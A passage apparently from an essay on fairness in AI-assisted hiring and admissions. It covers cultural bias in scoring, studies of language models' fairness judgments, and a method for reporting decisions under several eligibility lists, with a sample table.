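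The storytelling measure also involves a judgment, because it rewards candidates who describe a situation, their task, what they did and the result, a format that British careers advisers commonly teach. A candidate who was never taught it loses points for lack of coaching, much as Tom might for lack of mathematics lessons. Rao and colleagues suggest having the model explain low scores, so that a recruiter who knows the local culture can overrule it.

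Other researchers have tested models' ideas of fairness more directly. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four models divided goods differently from people, mainly because they had a different attitude to giving recipients shares that each would value equally. Dividing goods doesn't show how models judge what people have earned. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) comes closer to testing this, with a questionnaire in several languages that measures support for equality and support for proportional rewards separately. But its prompt forbids models to qualify their answers, and a model that endorses proportional rewards in a questionnaire may not apply that principle when ranking CVs.

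*Fair Like Us?* (2026) extends the comparison with people by setting models' own fairness judgments beside matched human responses. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that the major hiring experiments have mostly used English prompts and Western-style CVs, and that their results may not carry over to Japan.

Models may therefore lean towards Western ideas of merit, but these studies don't establish whose view of desert the models apply. A vendor could find out more by giving its model the problem of the two workers and the six dollars in Norwegian, Hindi and Chinese. It could then show the model, in each language, pairs of CVs with equal marks, one from a strong school and one from a weak school, and check whether its preference changed. The vendor would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

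### Reporting decisions under several boundaries

Whoever sets the boundary, a selector can show how much depends on it by running the same applications through several versions. For the university with eight applicants and four places, the report would look like this:

| Applicant's score | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted under how many of the four lists | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

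Whatever the university lists, one applicant is always admitted and another always rejected. Whether the other six get in depends on the list, and so on a decision about responsibility that the university might otherwise not have noticed making. The report could add the average score of those admitted under each list, so that people who favour a longer list can see how much it lowers the average.

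An accounting firm could publish the same figures for each hiring round, along with the kinds of applicants who gain or lose under each list. If 95 of 100 offers stayed the same across the lists, the firm and its critics could stop arguing about most of them, but if only 40 did, the firm would find it hard to call its choice of features technical. Causal audits could include similar comparisons. Kareem and Çeliktaş already recalculate their harm rate for four strengths of a hidden common cause, and could also recalculate it with different paths allowed.

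An applicant admitted under three lists in the table has no better claim than one admitted under a single list, if that single list is the right one. A firm could also raise the number of lists that admit an applicant by adding near copies of a list it liked, or make its decisions look stable by testing only lists that leave out schooling. A regulator or a panel of past applicants should therefore choose at least some of the lists, including one that the firm would rather not test.
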